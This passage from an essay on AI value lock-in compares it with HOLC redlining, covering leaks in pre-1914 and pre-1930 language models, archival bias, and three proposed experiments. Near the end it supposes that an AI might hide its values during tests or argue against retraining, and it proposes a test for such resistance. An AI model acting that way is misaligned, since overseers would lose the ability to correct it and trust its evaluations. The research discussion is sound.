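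Some leaks bear directly on moral questions. TypewriterLM, whose training text should contain nothing from after 1913, produced an answer about the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced this to the library records, which can date every volume of a long-running series by the year the series began. Talkie also has information about Roosevelt's presidency and the United Nations. New prefaces to old books can also leak later information.

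Leaked values are harder to find than leaked facts. A model that mentions the Civil Rights Act was obviously trained on modern text, but one whose answers condemn segregation may have learned that from people who opposed it in 1910. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their tests could miss such leaks. To limit the leaks, they allowed only answers whose words, apart from common ones such as "the", came from a source written before 1914. Talkie is less suitable for moral experiments because it was trained with a modern judge. Researchers could start from the untuned version instead, which can continue a text but can't reliably answer questions.

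#### Whose morality survived

Even a model with no leaks would be a poor record of what most people believed. About 98 percent of TypewriterLM's training text comes from books in Harvard's libraries. People who could not write or find a publisher are mostly missing, much like the borrowers a bank refused. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth, in *History LLMs*, repeat a warning that these models can reproduce colonial hierarchies because they depend on which archives survived and who digitised them. *How to deal with machine learning bias in economic history* (2026) adds that a model may take a source literally, without accounting for its author's position in society.

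A cut-off date sets only the end of the period a model learns from. As Digital Humanities Now's *Are “Vintage LLMs” the start of a new humanistic field?* (2026) points out, Talkie learned from texts written before 1930 as well as in that year. Its answer to a moral question may therefore mix the views of several generations. Researchers can still use it as a starting point with unusual values for an experiment, as long as nobody presents those values as the opinion of people in 1930.

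### Where the comparison with redlining holds

The HOLC issued its own maps, but appraisers, lenders and the FHA were already using similar methods. Similarly, a few companies decide how the leading AI models answer, but Levine and colleagues note that modern models are all closely related because they learned, directly or indirectly, from the web. Values could become more uniform without any company intending it. Comparing two companies' models would miss any influence they share, just as comparing houses on either side of an HOLC boundary misses redlining by lenders who drew their lines elsewhere.

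Adoption by many users is a closer match and much easier to document. Historians still argue about who saw the maps, but a company can check its logs to see which version of a model answered which question. Copies of one model also behave more alike than thousands of loan officers did, so a single mistake could spread further.

The comparison with lending is weakest when outcomes seem to confirm the standard. In the earlier lending example, a false prediction that 30 percent of borrowers would default led to a default rate of only 20 percent, so anyone who made the loans could see the error. Suppose instead that 60 percent of a model's users support a policy, the model starts to recommend it, and a year later 70 percent support it. The model now represents its users better, but no later event, such as a loan repayment, will show whether the extra 10 points were a mistake. Exploration, the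 most direct remedy for missing loan outcomes, has no obvious equivalent for values, because a company can find out what people who don't use its model think, but not who is right.

Outsiders were able to partly correct redlining because lenders answered to Congress, which answered to voters. Many of the gaps along the HOLC's lines narrowed after 1970. This offers some reassurance about today's AI companies, which also answer to governments. But redlining can't show whether the scenario in *AGI and Lock-in*, where no outsider has any power left, is possible, because nobody who practised redlining came close to that kind of control.

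Researchers could also compare the mapped cities with towns too small for the HOLC to survey. A chatbot that people use all over the world leaves no obvious comparison group. People who avoid it differ from those who use it, and they still read articles that it helped to write. The best substitutes are temporary gaps in access, such as those caused by an outage or a staggered release, and these may be too short to reveal an effect that takes decades to appear.

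Finally, a capable AI system might act to preserve its own values, which a redlining map can't do. If it expected retraining to change its values, it could hide them during tests or argue against the change. MacAskill describes a human version, in which someone who can edit their own mind chooses to obey a religious teacher and to keep wanting to obey. The redlining records don't help estimate how often AI systems would act this way.

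### Three studies that could count against lock-in

The clearest sign of lock-in is that two systems that start out different stay different even when they receive the same new evidence. Researchers could test this with the earliest and latest versions of Ranke-4B. They would train both on text from the following decades, one decade at a time, mixed with a growing share of each model's own answers. For comparison, they would train another copy of each on the later text alone.

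Suppose the two versions begin 20 percentage points apart on a set of moral questions. If the gap shrinks to 14 points, then 10, then 7, and keeps shrinking at the same rate in both conditions, that would be evidence against lock-in. If it levels off at 12 points only when the models learn from their own answers, that would be evidence for lock-in. The main practical problem is that most later books are still under copyright. Court judgments and parliamentary debates would be easier to get, but they represent even fewer people.

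In a second study, researchers could divide 2,000 volunteers into 40 groups of 50 and give each group its own chatbot for six months. They would retrain half of the chatbots every month on their own group's conversations and leave the rest unchanged. Surveys outside the chats would measure the volunteers' opinions on questions where a change does little harm, such as table manners or the duties of neighbours.

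If opinions within the groups became no more alike with retraining than without it, the loop would have added nothing. Members of a group influence one another through their chatbot, so the study would have 40 independent units, not 2,000. With 20 groups in each half, it would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations between group averages, so a null result would rule out only large effects. If a difference did appear, the researchers should give everyone the same chatbot. If opinions then drifted back, the result would show persistence without lock-in.

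The third study would repeat the WildChat analysis with better controls. An AI company could release each update to a random half of its users a month early, and record whether that update had learned from recent conversations. Changes among users still on the old version would show the effect of news and seasons. If diversity fell as much after updates that contained no new user data, learning from users could not explain the drop. Outside researchers would need the company's logs. The study could test for a feedback loop, but a month is far too short to test for lock-in.

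All three designs assume that the model doesn't try to influence its own retraining. The first could test this assumption with a modern model capable of understanding its situation. Researchers would tell some copies that the next round of training was meant to change their moral views, and tell the others nothing. If both groups changed equally fast, that would be evidence against deliberate resistance, at least in that model.
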